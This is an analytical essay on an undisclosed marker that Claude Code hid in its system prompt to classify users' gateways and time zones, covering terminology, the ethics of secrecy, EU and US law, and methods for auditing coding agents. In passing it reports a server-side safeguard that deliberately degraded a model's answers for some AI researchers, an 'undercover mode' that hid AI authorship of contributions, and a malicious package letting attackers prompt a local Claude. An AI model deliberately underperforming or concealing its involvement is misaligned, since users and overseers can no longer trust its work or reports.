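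The marker does not meet Shirey's definition of spyware, which requires an intruder, because Anthropic wrote the code and shipped it in its own signed program. Definitions that require secret installation are harder to apply, since users knowingly installed Claude Code but did not know that version 2.1.91 had added this function.

SP 800-28 avoids that difficulty by describing a program embedded in another application, and it is the closest match. But the marker did not contact Anthropic by itself. It was included in requests the user was already making, some of which never reached Anthropic.

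None of these definitions sets a minimum amount of information. A single bit could reveal whether a journalist's computer contains a particular leaked document, and secretly sending that bit would be serious spying. The marker's small size is therefore a poor defence, and the content of its three bits matters more.

The ISO definition requires private or confidential information, such as passwords or the websites a person visits most. A time zone is much less sensitive, and Antiy notes that Anthropic's privacy policy already lists it among the technical data the company receives automatically. The type of gateway is more revealing, because Antiy argues that it can indicate how a company's network is arranged, which AI suppliers it uses and whether somebody is evading regional restrictions. A programmer in China could lose their account for evading those restrictions.

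Antiy nevertheless rejected the word "spyware", because outsiders could not establish how the server used the marker or whether Anthropic had malicious intent. This reason holds under the definitions that require malicious code, and is consistent with Thereallo's judgement. It does not hold under the definition in SP 800-28, which requires neither malice nor any particular use of the information.

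Malwarebytes sells software that removes spyware, but it did not call the marker spyware. Belanger's "spyware-like" is a reasonable compromise. Shirey's examples of what spyware collects include files, passwords and keystrokes, and many readers would assume that LegitMichel777 meant that kind of collection. Shirey also advised writers of internet standards to define the term whenever they used it, because people use it in many ways.

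The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 used a more alarming word, "Trojan", which means a harmful function inside a program that looks useful. The outlet wrote in its headline, *中国用户被针对！Anthropic承认私藏“木马”Claude信任崩塌，网友直呼太可怕* (2026), that Anthropic had admitted to hiding one. Shihipar had in fact admitted to an experiment against reselling and distillation. Claude Code did contain a concealed function, but calling it a Trojan assumes that the function was harmful.

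### Backdoor

NIST's *backdoor* entry defines the term as "an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system". Another definition in the same entry describes a malicious program that listens for commands arriving over a network. Shirey's definition is broader and covers any feature that gives access to part of a system outside the usual procedure. Such a feature can be an accident, the work of an intruder or a deliberate choice by the manufacturer, and it doesn't have to be malicious. Shirey's example is an operating system with hidden accounts for the manufacturer's repair technicians.

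Anthropic therefore can't reject the label "backdoor" by pointing out that it wrote the code itself or meant no harm. Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026), a security bulletin from August, lists a backdoor that the vendor had installed in at least 20 Zbtlink router models.

The marker was not a backdoor because it did not give anyone access to anything. Penligent looked for the usual signs, such as a way around a login, a remote command line or a hidden service waiting for instructions, and found no evidence of them. Claude Code was already running on the computer with the user's permission, and programs routinely look up the time zone, so reading that setting is weak grounds for calling the marker a backdoor.

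OSV's *MAL-2026-13209* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a malicious package from August 2026 that disguised the address it contacted and switched on a feature that its documentation presented as optional. The marker was similar in that it used scrambled lists and an undocumented check. But the package also let an attacker send prompts to a copy of Claude on the victim's computer, which ran them using the victim's paid subscription. OSV called this combination a backdoor. The date sentence gave Anthropic no comparable way to send in commands.

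The NVDB's description fits spyware better than it fits the label "backdoor". The Reuters report in Hiru News' *China flags “backdoor” concerns in Claude Code* (2026) translates it as a "built-in monitoring mechanism". The advice to upgrade was also too weak for a real backdoor. If strangers had been able to get into people's computers for three months, the NVDB should have told users to look for signs of a break-in and change their passwords.

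Alibaba's memo, which Belanger quotes, put Claude Code on a list of software "with security vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and nobody has shown how an attacker could exploit the marker. Claude Code has had real vulnerabilities, some of which let attackers run code or exposed API credentials. Penligent warns against confusing these with the marker just because they affected the same product.

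Antiy wanted proof of malice before it would say "spyware", and preferred "backdoor risk". That term is milder but still misleading, and Antiy used it without any evidence of access. It seems to have been thinking partly of the trained triggers in *Sleeper Agents*, but there is no evidence that the marker worked that way. Antiy also said that its view matched that of the "relevant national authorities", which may have influenced its choice of words.

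In the more technical parts of its report, Antiy calls the marker an "implicit environment marking mechanism". This is clumsy but much more accurate.

### Covert channel and fingerprinting

The verification report on GitHub identified the marker as a covert channel, according to ChinaTechNews. NIST defines a covert channel as a channel within a system that two cooperating parties use to pass information against the system's security policy, without exceeding their own access rights. For example, a program allowed to read secret files but not to send messages could fill and empty the disk in a pattern that a second program can decode.

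NIST's definition partly fits. Claude Code and Anthropic's server were the two cooperating parties, and Claude Code was allowed both to read the time zone and to send requests. But the definition covers only channels inside a system, and the marker crossed the internet. Anthropic also did not break its own security policy, though it may have broken the policy of a customer that wanted to approve every type of data leaving its network.

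MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, defines a covert channel as a path that carries information in a way the system's designers did not intend, which raises the same problem. Claude Code's designers did intend it, but a company that set up a gateway to control what its staff sent to Anthropic did not. The term therefore fits the customer's point of view better than Anthropic's. Antiy's other term, "context side-channel", fits less well, because a side channel usually leaks information as a by-product, and Anthropic built the marker on purpose.

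Fingerprinting usually means recognising a device by a rare combination of details, such as its fonts, screen size and time zone. ChinaTechNews wrote of "covert user fingerprinting", and the OECD entry also uses the word "fingerprinting". The entry is a poor authority because the explanation for its "AI incident" rating is about a boss whose use of AI harmed employees' mental health.

The marker used one detail common in fingerprinting, but Penligent found that the code sorted users into categories and did not create a unique identifier.

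A looser meaning of "fingerprint" fits the marker better. Penligent notes that Anthropic has described using "behavioral fingerprinting" to find distillation, where the fingerprint is a pattern typical of a kind of activity and many accounts can share it. Schmalbach's title also refers to fingerprinting routers rather than people, and the marker helped to recognise a type of gateway.

### How the labels apply to similar mechanisms

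If Claude Code had sent the same three bits in a documented telemetry field, "steganography" would be the wrong word. Most of the case for "spyware" would also disappear, though someone could still object under the coalition's definition if users could not refuse. "Tracker" would be just as accurate, since the coalition's definition of tracking software does not depend on secrecy.

If the hidden marker had also recorded the names of files on the computer, sending even "merger-plan.docx" (128 bits) would have taken 43 requests at three bits each. File names can reveal clients, unreleased products and legal disputes, so this version would meet the ISO definition as well as the one in SP 800-28. It would also have undermined Anthropic's assurance, reported by Penligent, that Claude Code's operational telemetry does not include file paths. It would be fair to call this version "spyware", but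 not a "backdoor", because the marker would still only send information out.

Anthropic also puts hidden marks in the text that Claude writes. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that the company signed a code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and that Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026 add an imperceptible watermark to their text. Anthropic is adding the watermark to older models too. Some files also carry signed information showing that Claude processed them. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* notes that the announcement does not cover audio or video, which Claude does not generate.

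The watermark and the marker both hide a signal in ordinary-looking text, and Claude Code has used both. The watermark is in Claude's answer and indicates that Claude probably produced or edited the text, while the marker was in the request and indicated something about the user's setup. Anthropic says it applies the watermark wherever Claude is offered, so it does not single out users in Shanghai. If Anthropic added an account number to the watermark, it could become a tracker in the everyday sense, because anyone able to read it could trace a copied paragraph back to a customer.

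Anthropic announced the watermark but limits the tool for detecting it to certain organisations, such as regulators, researchers and news media. Anthropic kept the marker secret, but after Thereallo published the code, anyone who could inspect a request could read the marker.

### The most accurate description

The marker was an undisclosed signal that Claude Code hid in the system prompt using steganography. It classified the user's gateway and time zone. Penligent described it in nearly the same way, as a "covert environment-classification channel". It still put "backdoor" in its title, explaining that many people search for the story under that name.

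"Tracker" is the least misleading of the popular labels. It correctly suggests that Anthropic was gathering information about users, but it also suggests a history of each person's activity, which the marker did not contain. "Spyware" conveys the secrecy better but makes people worry about their files and passwords. "Backdoor" is wrong about the marker and draws attention away from the access that Claude Code openly has.

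## Whether hiding the check was justified

Even the marker's critics mostly accept that Anthropic may look for resellers. Thereallo wrote that developer tools can enforce terms and that companies can protect their models. The dispute is about secrecy. Anthropic hid which domains it was looking for, where in the request it put the result, and the fact that Claude Code was checking at all. It had decent reasons to hide the first two, but much weaker reasons to hide that the check existed.

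### The case for secrecy

The case for hiding the check rests on the premise that a provider may enforce its own terms. Anthropic's contracts give it broad rights to do so. Antiy notes that the commercial terms allow Anthropic to act against abuse and suspend customers. Claude Code's legal documentation also forbids outside developers from routing their users' requests through personal Claude logins, and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce this without prior notice.

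Antiy rejects the premise, at least for regional bans. It argues that Anthropic trained Claude on the knowledge of the whole world, China included, and so owes the whole world its service. In its view, a company may restrict dangerous uses but not whole populations. If that were right, the marker would have been just as wrong if Anthropic had fully documented it, so the argument doesn't bear on whether hiding it was justified. The argument also wouldn't exempt resellers who pay with stolen cards from restrictions, wherever they live.

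A better argument against hiding the check is that the right to enforce terms doesn't include a right to do it secretly. Anthropic could have told users that Claude Code checks custom addresses for links to resellers and unsupported regions, and reports the result, without revealing which domains it looked for or how it used apostrophes to report what it found.

Defenders of the marker reply that abusers adapt to any check they know about. This is the strongest part of their case, and it is a good objection to one of Thereallo's suggestions, that Claude Code send the result openly in a documented telemetry field. A reseller's gateway could delete the field or overwrite it with a harmless value. If every copy of Claude Code sent the field, Anthropic could notice when it was missing, but a forged value would not look suspicious. Using a labelled field would therefore mean accepting a weaker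 check than the hidden marker.

That justifies hiding the punctuation, but it does much less to justify hiding that there was a check. A general notice would have prompted some resellers to look for the signal, but the resale trade already employed people to read Anthropic's client code for changes in its detection methods. Resellers would have learned little from the notice that they didn't already suspect, while ordinary customers, who had no reason to suspect anything, would have learned much more.

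Hidden code in a program that runs on customers' own computers also won't stay hidden indefinitely. The marker stayed hidden for 89 days, from its first release to the Reddit post. Anthropic should have expected somebody to find it and weighed the likely reaction when deciding whether to hide it.

Shihipar's word "experiment" suggests another defence. Psychologists sometimes mislead the people they study because telling them the truth would spoil the result, and a company might likewise hide a check for two weeks to measure how much of its traffic comes from resellers. But psychologists are expected to explain the deception to participants afterwards, whereas Anthropic explained itself only after outsiders had published the code.

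The signal was tiny and affected only people who had rerouted their requests, which is a further premise of the argument for hiding it. But rerouting is not a sign of wrongdoing. Anthropic documents the base URL setting and supports company gateways, so the client was checking people who used a feature as Anthropic intended. Some of them would have sent the same apostrophe as a reseller's customers. The signal's small size is also a reason against secrecy, because disclosing it would have caused Anthropic little embarrassment.

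### What the privacy policy covered

The last premise is that Anthropic had already told users about this kind of collection. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' legal documents, reproduces the clause of the privacy policy that lists "time zone setting" among the data a user's device sends automatically, along with the device type, internet provider, IP address and advertising identifiers. Anthropic had therefore reserved the right to collect far more than three bits. Under the policy, Anthropic also uses personal data to prevent abuse and enforce its terms of service.

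Some of the marker's defenders quoted a clause that took effect only after Anthropic had removed the marker. The clause seems to fit even better, since it covers information about "third-party applications, services, and content you integrate or interact with", which describes a gateway quite well. But ConductAtlas has compared the policy's versions, and those words come from one that took effect on 8 July, about a week after the removal. Anthropic had published that version on 8 June, so people could have read it before it applied.

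The version in force while the marker was active dates from 12 January. Its usage clause covers the links users click, the pages they view and "other information about how you use the Services". A lawyer could stretch that last phrase to include the type of gateway, but hardly any reader would have thought of gateways.

The January policy also did not apply when Anthropic processed data for a business customer, such as an employer that gave its staff Claude accounts. It referred those people to their employer's policies, but the employer could not have described a check it didn't know about. The policy that supposedly informed users therefore wasn't written for engineers using an approved company gateway.

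Even a customer with a personal account would not have learned that the check changed the punctuation of their prompts. Someone who reads that Anthropic collects time zones will expect an entry in a log. Antiy similarly argues that users think of telemetry as the route by which a program reports on them, and that the marker took a different route, which they could neither see nor audit. Antiy accepts that a company might use time zones to help comply with regional rules, but objects that agreeing to abuse checks in general is not the same as agreeing to an invisible classification.

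### The case against secrecy

Thereallo's main argument is that hiding the signal "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Users can't see what happens on Anthropic's servers, so they have to take the company's word on how long it keeps their code or whether it trains on their conversations. The client is one of the few places where outsiders can compare the company's conduct with its documentation. When they did, they found a channel that the documentation left out, so it is reasonable to trust the assurances they can't check a little less.

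The best reply is that Anthropic hid the check but, as far as anyone has shown, did not lie. It never denied that Claude Code contained such a check. A shop that doesn't tell customers where its hidden cameras are may still be honest about its refunds. Similarly, a company could hide a check meant to catch resellers and still keep every promise it has made about customers' code.

This reply limits the damage but doesn't remove it. The shop usually has a sign at the door saying there are cameras. Anthropic also went to some trouble to keep the signal out of the places where a careful customer would look. Customers are entitled to treat that as evidence of how the company behaves when disclosure is inconvenient.

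The Chinese blogger whose post Huxiu republished went further, warning that the check targeted China now but might later target another country. Anthropic could have changed the lists in any release, but it could also have added such code before April, as could the maker of any closed program that updates itself. The marker made the warning more believable because it showed that Anthropic was willing to use such code, at least on people it regarded as breaking its rules.

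Belanger reported that privacy advocates drew the same conclusion. They were especially surprised because Anthropic had refused to let the US government use Claude to surveil Americans, and had gone to court over the resulting dispute. The charge of hypocrisy is exaggerated, since a note about someone's gateway is far from mass surveillance. But a company that asks for credit for its restraint can expect people to hold it to a higher standard.

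Trust became a practical problem again in November, when Claessens (2026), in *Claude Code a transmis les adresses mail de ses utilisateurs*, reported that Claude Code had passed users' email addresses to outside services without their permission. Anthropic had received warnings for months before it acknowledged the problem, apologised and began to release fixes. There is no known connection with the marker, and the apology suggests that the leak was a fault rather than a policy. But Anthropic needed its customers to believe that the leak was an accident, and those who remembered the events of July had a reason to hesitate.

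### Antiy's four tests

Antiy proposed that even a check meant only to enforce the rules should meet four conditions: transparency, proportionality, minimisation and a way to appeal. Antiy is a hostile source, but the conditions are sensible and the marker doesn't fail all of them.

Antiy defines transparency as users knowing which signals the client adds to their requests. The marker plainly failed that test. Anthropic's best reply is that the test is too strict. Hardly any fraud-detection system could pass it, because telling users exactly which signals the client sends also tells resellers. A fairer test would require Anthropic to disclose only that it checks gateways and why. The marker failed that too, unless the general wording in the privacy policy counts as disclosure.

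Anthropic has a good case that the check was proportionate, meaning that its goal was important enough to justify the method. It was dealing with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and the signal it used didn't touch anyone's files. Antiy objects that details about a user's setup are more sensitive when they come from an agent that can read code and run commands than when they come from a web page. This seems wrong, because a time zone reveals the same thing whichever program reports it, though the agent's access is a reason to inspect the agent closely. A stronger objection is that the marker did little against distillation, the more serious of the two problems it was meant to address. Proportionality also depends on what Anthropic did with the marks. Using them to choose which accounts a person should look at would be much easier to defend than using them to close accounts automatically.

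The marker did best on minimisation, which means collecting only what the check needs. Claude Code sent a category for the gateway instead of its full address, which would have been more useful to Anthropic and more revealing about the customer. The main exception is the entry "cn", which covered every Chinese address.

The marker failed the last test badly. Antiy wants users to be able to see why a company has blocked or slowed their account and to correct mistakes, but they can't correct a classification they don't know about. The best reply is that a customer can contest a ban without knowing what triggered it, and that explaining the trigger would teach resellers to avoid it. But Anthropic could explain its suspicion without mentioning apostrophes. If it told a German carmaker that its gateway looked like a reseller's, the carmaker could send back its contract and settle the matter quickly.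 This failure would have mattered only if Anthropic acted on the marks.

### How banks and games companies do it

Banks also have to deal with people who change their behavior to avoid detection. They tell customers in their terms that they monitor payments for fraud, but they don't publish the amounts or patterns that lead them to block a card. When a bank blocks a customer's card abroad, it often sends a message to ask whether the payment was genuine, so a mistake can be fixed in minutes.

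Anti-money-laundering law is the best precedent for stricter secrecy. In many countries, it forbids a bank from telling customers that it has reported them to the authorities. But legislators made that rule in public, and anyone can find out that banks file such reports.

Online games are a closer comparison, because anti-cheat software runs on the player's own computer. Valve, the company behind the Steam games store, openly labels the games that use its anti-cheat system, VAC, but keeps its detection methods secret. In February 2014 players discovered that VAC was searching their computers' record of recently looked-up internet addresses. Valve's head, Gabe Newell, explained on Reddit that sellers of paid cheats ran servers to confirm that their customers had paid, and that VAC was looking for the addresses of those servers. The search ran only after VAC had found signs of a cheat, which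 happened on fewer than one in 1,000 players' machines. It led to 570 bans and worked for 13 days before the sellers got around it.

VAC checked something more private than a time zone, yet Valve still fared better than Anthropic. Players knew they were accepting some kind of inspection when they joined a protected game, and Newell gave the kind of figures that Shihipar left out.

Anthropic could have followed the same model by announcing that Claude Code looks for unauthorised resale, while keeping the domains and the apostrophes secret. The check might have lasted a few weeks less. Anthropic was justified in checking gateways and hiding the details, but because that loss would have been small, it was not justified in hiding the check itself.

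### EU law on reading a user's device

The EU law that fits the marker most closely is the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, best known for cookie banners. Under Article 5(3), anyone who stores information on a user's device, or gains access to information already there, must first explain the purpose clearly and get the user's consent. The rule does not apply to access whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication, or to access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. In *Planet49*, a 2019 case about cookies, the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data.

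Claude Code read two settings already on the computer, the time zone and the base URL. Anthropic might argue that it never gained access to them, because the program compared them locally and sent only a conclusion. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this kind of argument in its Guidelines 2/2023 on the scope of Article 5(3). In the Board's view, a company gains access when it distributes software that makes the device send information out, and information the software works out locally can count once it leaves the device. One company can give the instruction and another receive the data, so the fact that marked requests went to a gateway first probably wouldn't help Anthropic. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show how regulators read the article.

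Nobody has produced evidence that users consented, so the case would depend mainly on whether the check was "strictly necessary". Claude Code had to read the base URL to know where to send the request, but it did not have to compare the address with 147 domains to fix a user's bug. Anthropic could reply that no online service can survive without abuse checks, so they are part of providing the service. But Claude Code worked without the marker before April and has worked without it since July, so Anthropic would find it very hard to prove that the check was strictly necessary.

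A regulator would also need an affected user in the EU, such as an engineer in Stuttgart behind a gateway ending in .cn. It is less clear whether the rule covers a colleague in Berlin whose gateway matched nothing, because Claude Code read that person's settings too but then sent a normal date.

No complaint about the marker itself is known. The closest is about Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app. Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner in Malta, filed it with the country's data protection authority on 27 April 2026. On his blog, That Privacy Guy, he describes how the app wrote a 411-byte configuration file into the folders of seven browsers every time it started. The file allowed certain browser extensions to communicate with a program outside the browser's protective sandbox. Hanff had not installed the extensions, so he argues that the files can't have been necessary for anything he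 had asked for.

Galaxus, an online retailer that also publishes technology news, reported that other data protection experts confirmed Hanff's findings but doubted that the app had broken the law. His case is also about storing information, whereas the marker involved reading it, so a ruling in his favour would support a complaint about the marker but not settle it.

On 5 May the Maltese authority passed the complaint to Ireland, where Anthropic has its European company, without ruling on it. It said it could enforce the ePrivacy rules only against organisations established in Malta, and later told Hanff to take the ePrivacy part of his complaint to the Irish regulator himself. Hanff says, based on a reply he received several years ago, that the Irish regulator refuses ePrivacy complaints from people who live elsewhere. If it still does, a Maltese user with a good case about the marker might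 find no regulator willing to hear it.

### The GDPR's transparency duties

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, applies only to personal data. The marker would count as personal data if Anthropic could connect it to an identifiable person, as it could for anyone using their own account. For a reseller's customer, that depends on whether the gateway passed on something like an email address.

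The post on Huxiu claims that the marker violated the GDPR because companies have to tell users what they collect, why and how. It offers no legal analysis, and it is concerned with users in China, whom the GDPR would not normally protect against an American company. The post also cites Apple's App Store review rules, which don't apply to Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it outside the store.

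The claim is more plausible for users in Europe. Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to process personal data fairly and transparently. Under Article 13, when a company collects data from someone, it must tell them its purposes and legal basis. The article has no exception for checks that work better in secret, but it doesn't require the company to list every data field or explain its detection rules.

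Anthropic would presumably rely on its *Privacy Policy*. An earlier, undated version lists detecting and preventing violations of the company's terms as one of its legitimate interests, which are a recognised legal basis. The GDPR's preamble also accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. A regulator would have to decide whether such general wording gave fair notice of a concealed signal. The concealment would count against Anthropic, because fairness depends partly on what people can reasonably expect.

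For business accounts, Anthropic describes itself as a processor, a company that handles data on the customer's instructions, but no employer instructed it to add the marker. Under Article 28, a processor that decides for itself why and how to use personal data counts as a controller for that use, and a controller has to inform the people whose data it uses. Anthropic would struggle to show that it had informed its customers' employees, since its policy excluded them.

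The most important missing fact is what the server did with the marks. Anthropic states in its policy that it makes no decisions with legal or similarly significant effects based solely on automated processing. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts such decisions. If a program closed marked accounts without human review, Anthropic's statement may have been false, at least for a freelancer who depended on Claude Code for work. If Anthropic only counted the marks, doing so would not contradict the statement.

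Ireland's Data Protection Commission would probably lead any GDPR case. On 4 December 2026 it announced that it had raised critical concerns with several technology companies about AI agents. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) deals with training AI models on private messages and health data. It names no company and does not mention hidden signals.

### Deception under US law

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under a 1983 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. Leaving something out can be deceptive, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone.

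What Anthropic told its customers would therefore matter more than the code. Silence about a small check is hard to call deceptive on its own. It would be easier to call it deceptive if the documentation led customers to believe that turning off telemetry stopped Claude Code from reporting on their setup, because the marker apparently ignored that setting. The FTC would need to look at the exact wording customers saw between April and June.

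The privacy policy would help Anthropic but might not be enough. In 2009 the FTC accused the retailer Sears of deception over software that tracked customers online, even though Sears had described the tracking in a long licence agreement. Sears settled. But its software recorded nearly everything those customers did online, which many people would want to know before installing it.

It would be much harder to show that the marker was material. Most American customers used Anthropic's standard address and never sent the marker. Alibaba did change its behaviour when it found out, but Anthropic's terms already barred it as a customer. The case would be much stronger with evidence that ordinary customers cancelled because of the marker, or would have chosen another tool if they had known about it.

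Section 5 also covers unfair practices, but to prove one the FTC has to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. A business that lost its account because of a wrong mark might have suffered such an injury. So might customers who paid full price while Anthropic secretly gave them a weaker model, and they would probably have a good deception claim as well. Nobody has shown that either happened.

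## How users can check what a coding agent does

Claude Code contained the marker for 89 days before anyone reported it, although outsiders watch the program closely. Some developers had been comparing its system prompts across versions since 2025. Two or three days before the marker appeared, thousands of people were reading the program's source code, which Anthropic had published by accident.

The main reason the marker stayed hidden was probably that the code did nothing on most computers. A developer using Anthropic's standard address could record every byte Claude Code sent and find only a normal date. Resellers' customers sent marked dates, but few would have looked at the raw requests. The resellers could look, but one that noticed the apostrophe had more to gain by quietly replacing it than by publishing the discovery. The minified code, the scrambled lists, apostrophes that look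 alike on screen and release notes that didn't mention the marker also helped to hide it.

Anthropic also releases new versions often. The version number rose from 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 in those 89 days, an average of more than one release a day if Anthropic skipped no numbers.

### Reading the code and comparing versions

Reading the client's code can reveal functions that never run on the reader's machine. Thereallo found the marker this way while using a computer that would have sent a normal date.

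Inspecting Claude Code's program files is slow work. In *cchistory*, Zechner (2025) described reformatting the tool's main file and then having to remove a function that detected debuggers, which are tools for pausing a program and inspecting its data. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, version 2.1.113 of 17 April switched the command-line tool to a native binary, a kind of file that a text editor can't usefully display. These binaries are also large. An earlier one was 187 MB, according to vijaychauhanseo's *i reverse engineered claude code*.

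The binary still contained the minified JavaScript, so the switch didn't stop Thereallo from extracting the functions. AI has also made reading such code much easier. The Chinese blogger who decoded the domain list had Codex do much of the work.

Comparing two versions reduces the amount of code to read, but the build tool can rename functions in every release, so a direct comparison shows many changes that don't affect what the program does. Zechner avoided this by comparing the requests each version sends. His tool downloads each release of Claude Code, disables the check that stops old versions from running, and gives each one the prompt "hello". It then records the request, including the system prompt. A public website shows the differences between any two versions.

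The results are short enough for a person to read. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), a similar comparison of versions 1.x and 2.0, found only seven lines added to the system prompt and 26 removed. But Zechner's method would almost certainly have missed the marker. He recorded requests from inside the program and describes no custom base URL, so versions 2.1.90 and 2.1.91 would have produced the same date sentence.

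### Inspecting requests byte by byte

A tester can also record outgoing requests and examine the bytes. Penligent recommends using a disposable account and a made-up project, so no real code or passwords end up in the recording. The tester should save the raw bytes, not just a log or a screenshot.

The marker depended on the base URL, so the way a tester recorded the traffic affected what there was to find. The published code implies these results:

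| Test between April and June | Date sentence |
|---|---|
| Standard address, recorded inside the program | Normal |
| Standard address, recorded by a company's network proxy | Normal |
| Berlin time, base URL set to an unlisted gateway | Normal |
| Shanghai time, base URL set to a recording program on the same computer | Slashes |
| Berlin time, base URL set to a test server with "deepseek" in its hostname | U+02BC |

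Penligent suggests comparing at least the standard address with an approved company gateway, then changing one condition at a time. A tester in Berlin would normally have found nothing in the first comparison. To find a difference, they would have had to try a Chinese time zone or the name of a Chinese AI company, and before 30 June there was little reason to try either.

Malwarebytes advises developers to look for odd Unicode characters in system prompts. This check would have caught any of the three unusual apostrophes that the test produced, but not the slashes, which are ordinary characters.

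Request tests are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding something unexpected. The best approach is to read the code for conditions that change what the program sends and then test those conditions, which is roughly what Schmalbach did.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a computer check that a file came from a particular developer and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show what the program does. Thereallo's copy of Claude Code contained the marker and had a valid signature from Anthropic.

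Signatures are still worth checking because attackers sometimes slip malicious code into popular packages, and a missing or invalid signature can expose this. Recording a program's hash, a short value calculated from the whole file, also helps. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so if a researcher finds hidden code in one file, other users can quickly check whether they have the same file.

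But a client can behave differently without any change to its file. In April, the blog mobiles-han (2026) described two ways the leaked source code allowed this. Anthropic could switch features on or off during a session. For business customers, Claude Code also checked a server every hour for new settings, which could include ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, and applied them immediately.

An engineer's copy could therefore have sent a normal date, then a marked one after receiving a new gateway address, with no change to its signature or hash. Thereallo's excerpt shows no remote switch for the marker itself, so anyone who read those functions could tell when they would run. With a remote switch, a reader could have found the function without knowing whether Anthropic had turned it on.

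None of these methods shows what happens on the server. Even a perfect audit of Claude Code, for example, would not have found the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 in June. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, the safeguard could change the prompt or adjust the model's internal workings to give worse answers to people doing certain kinds of AI research.

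### The source code leak of March 2026

At the end of March, Anthropic accidentally made the client much easier for outsiders to inspect. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that connects minified code to the original. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that the file pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found it and published the code, about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March, while most accounts date the leak to 31 March.

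Readers soon found features that Anthropic had not announced, including a protection against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on recorded conversations. A coding agent's system prompt normally describes the tools the model can use, such as one for editing files. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, by Engineer's Codex, explains that Claude Code could ask for decoy tool definitions in this prompt. A competitor's model trained on the recordings might then have learned to call tools that didn't exist.

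The code also used a list of swear words and phrases such as "this sucks" to record when users seemed frustrated. Kim, one of the developers who analysed the code, in *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), told Scientific American that the signal measured the product's health and did not change Claude's answers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology replied, in effect, that a simple signal can still have troubling uses, and that how a company uses it is a separate question. Both points also apply to the marker.

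Another feature, "undercover mode", removed references to Anthropic when Claude Code contributed to public projects. Scientific American says it made the contributions look entirely human-written. Trend Micro describes a narrower purpose, stopping the AI from revealing internal information when Anthropic's staff worked on such projects.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It said no sensitive customer data had leaked, promised measures to prevent a repeat and withdrew the package. It did not explain why the features were in the code, and it did not respond to Scientific American's questions. Anthropic did explain the purpose of the marker, but not why it had released it without telling users.

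The decoy tools most resemble the marker, since both were hidden defences against copying. But the decoys were meant to spoil a competitor's training data, while the marker gave Anthropic information about the user's setup. The frustration detector also collected information about users, arguably more personal than a time zone, but nobody has reported that Anthropic disguised this information as ordinary prompt text.

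The leaked code was version 2.1.88, three version numbers before the marker appeared. Schmalbach found that 2.1.90 still wrote the date in the simple way, so people reading the leaked code could not have found the marker. If Anthropic had accidentally leaked the code a week later, somebody would probably have noticed the strange function within days.

### The browser files from Claude Desktop

Alexander Hanff, who filed the complaint about Claude Desktop, found its browser files in April. He was debugging one of his own projects when he noticed one of the files in his Brave browser's folder.

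That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* describes how Hanff then checked a second computer. A single search found the files for all seven browsers, and they were identical. Claude Desktop's own log recorded 31 rounds of installation. macOS attaches a label to files to record which application wrote them, and Hanff found the same label on the browser files and the log.

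Hanff counted four browsers that received a file but were not installed on the computer. His own list of installed programs includes only two of the seven browsers that received one, Brave and Chrome, so the number should be five. According to Anthropic's documentation at the time, its browser integration did not yet support Brave, Arc and other browsers that received the file.

Antiy reproduced the behaviour. It reports that Anthropic later added a switch for users to authorise the connection, but it thought the underlying risk remained. The switch addressed Hanff's main complaint, that nobody had asked his permission.

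The files were easier to check than the marker in almost every way, because they were in plain text, stayed on the disk, and were listed in the program's own log of what it had written. Users didn't need to read code or set up a special test. But the files could have had worse consequences. The marker only sent information out, while the files let a matching Claude extension start a helper program with the user's full permissions. They had no effect unless the user installed that extension. The helper program had a valid Anthropic signature.

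### Which remedies would have exposed the marker

Publishing the client's source code would very probably have exposed the marker, or discouraged Anthropic from adding it. The March leak is the best evidence for this, because developers found the decoy tools and the frustration detector almost immediately. A scrambled list of domains in a public project would have attracted attention even from people who didn't understand the function that used it.

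Users can read the source code of some competing agents. OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex as open source in April 2025, and Google did the same with Gemini CLI two months later. Because Codex's code is public, the programmer Simon Willison could quote its instructions for GPT-5.5, which told the model not to talk about goblins or pigeons unless they were relevant. Anthropic does not publish the system prompt for Claude Code, although Willison notes that it is the only major laboratory to publish those of its chat products.

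Claude's customers can use an open-source client instead, but it may cost them more. In March, Kim reported that Anthropic had sent legal threats to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, over its use of Claude subscriptions. OpenCode had to remove its built-in Claude login. Customers could still pay by the token, but the cheapest way to use Claude heavily for programming was through a client they couldn't easily inspect.

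Anthropic can fairly object to open source because resellers would read the code too. It could not keep a list of suspicious domains secret in a public client, so it would have to run its checks on the server, without access to the customer's time zone setting.

Even when code is open, the program people download may not match the published source. In 2024 an attacker hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a common compression tool, partly by putting a malicious build script in the release archive but not in the public code repository. Reproducible builds let anyone compile the source and check that the result is identical to the official file. A build attestation is a weaker alternative. According to its documentation, Vigils, a small open-source project, provides an attestation that links each download to a particular version of the public code and the automated process that built it.

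Neither alone would have exposed the marker. Anthropic could have built Claude Code reproducibly with the marker included, and outsiders would have had no source code to compare it with.

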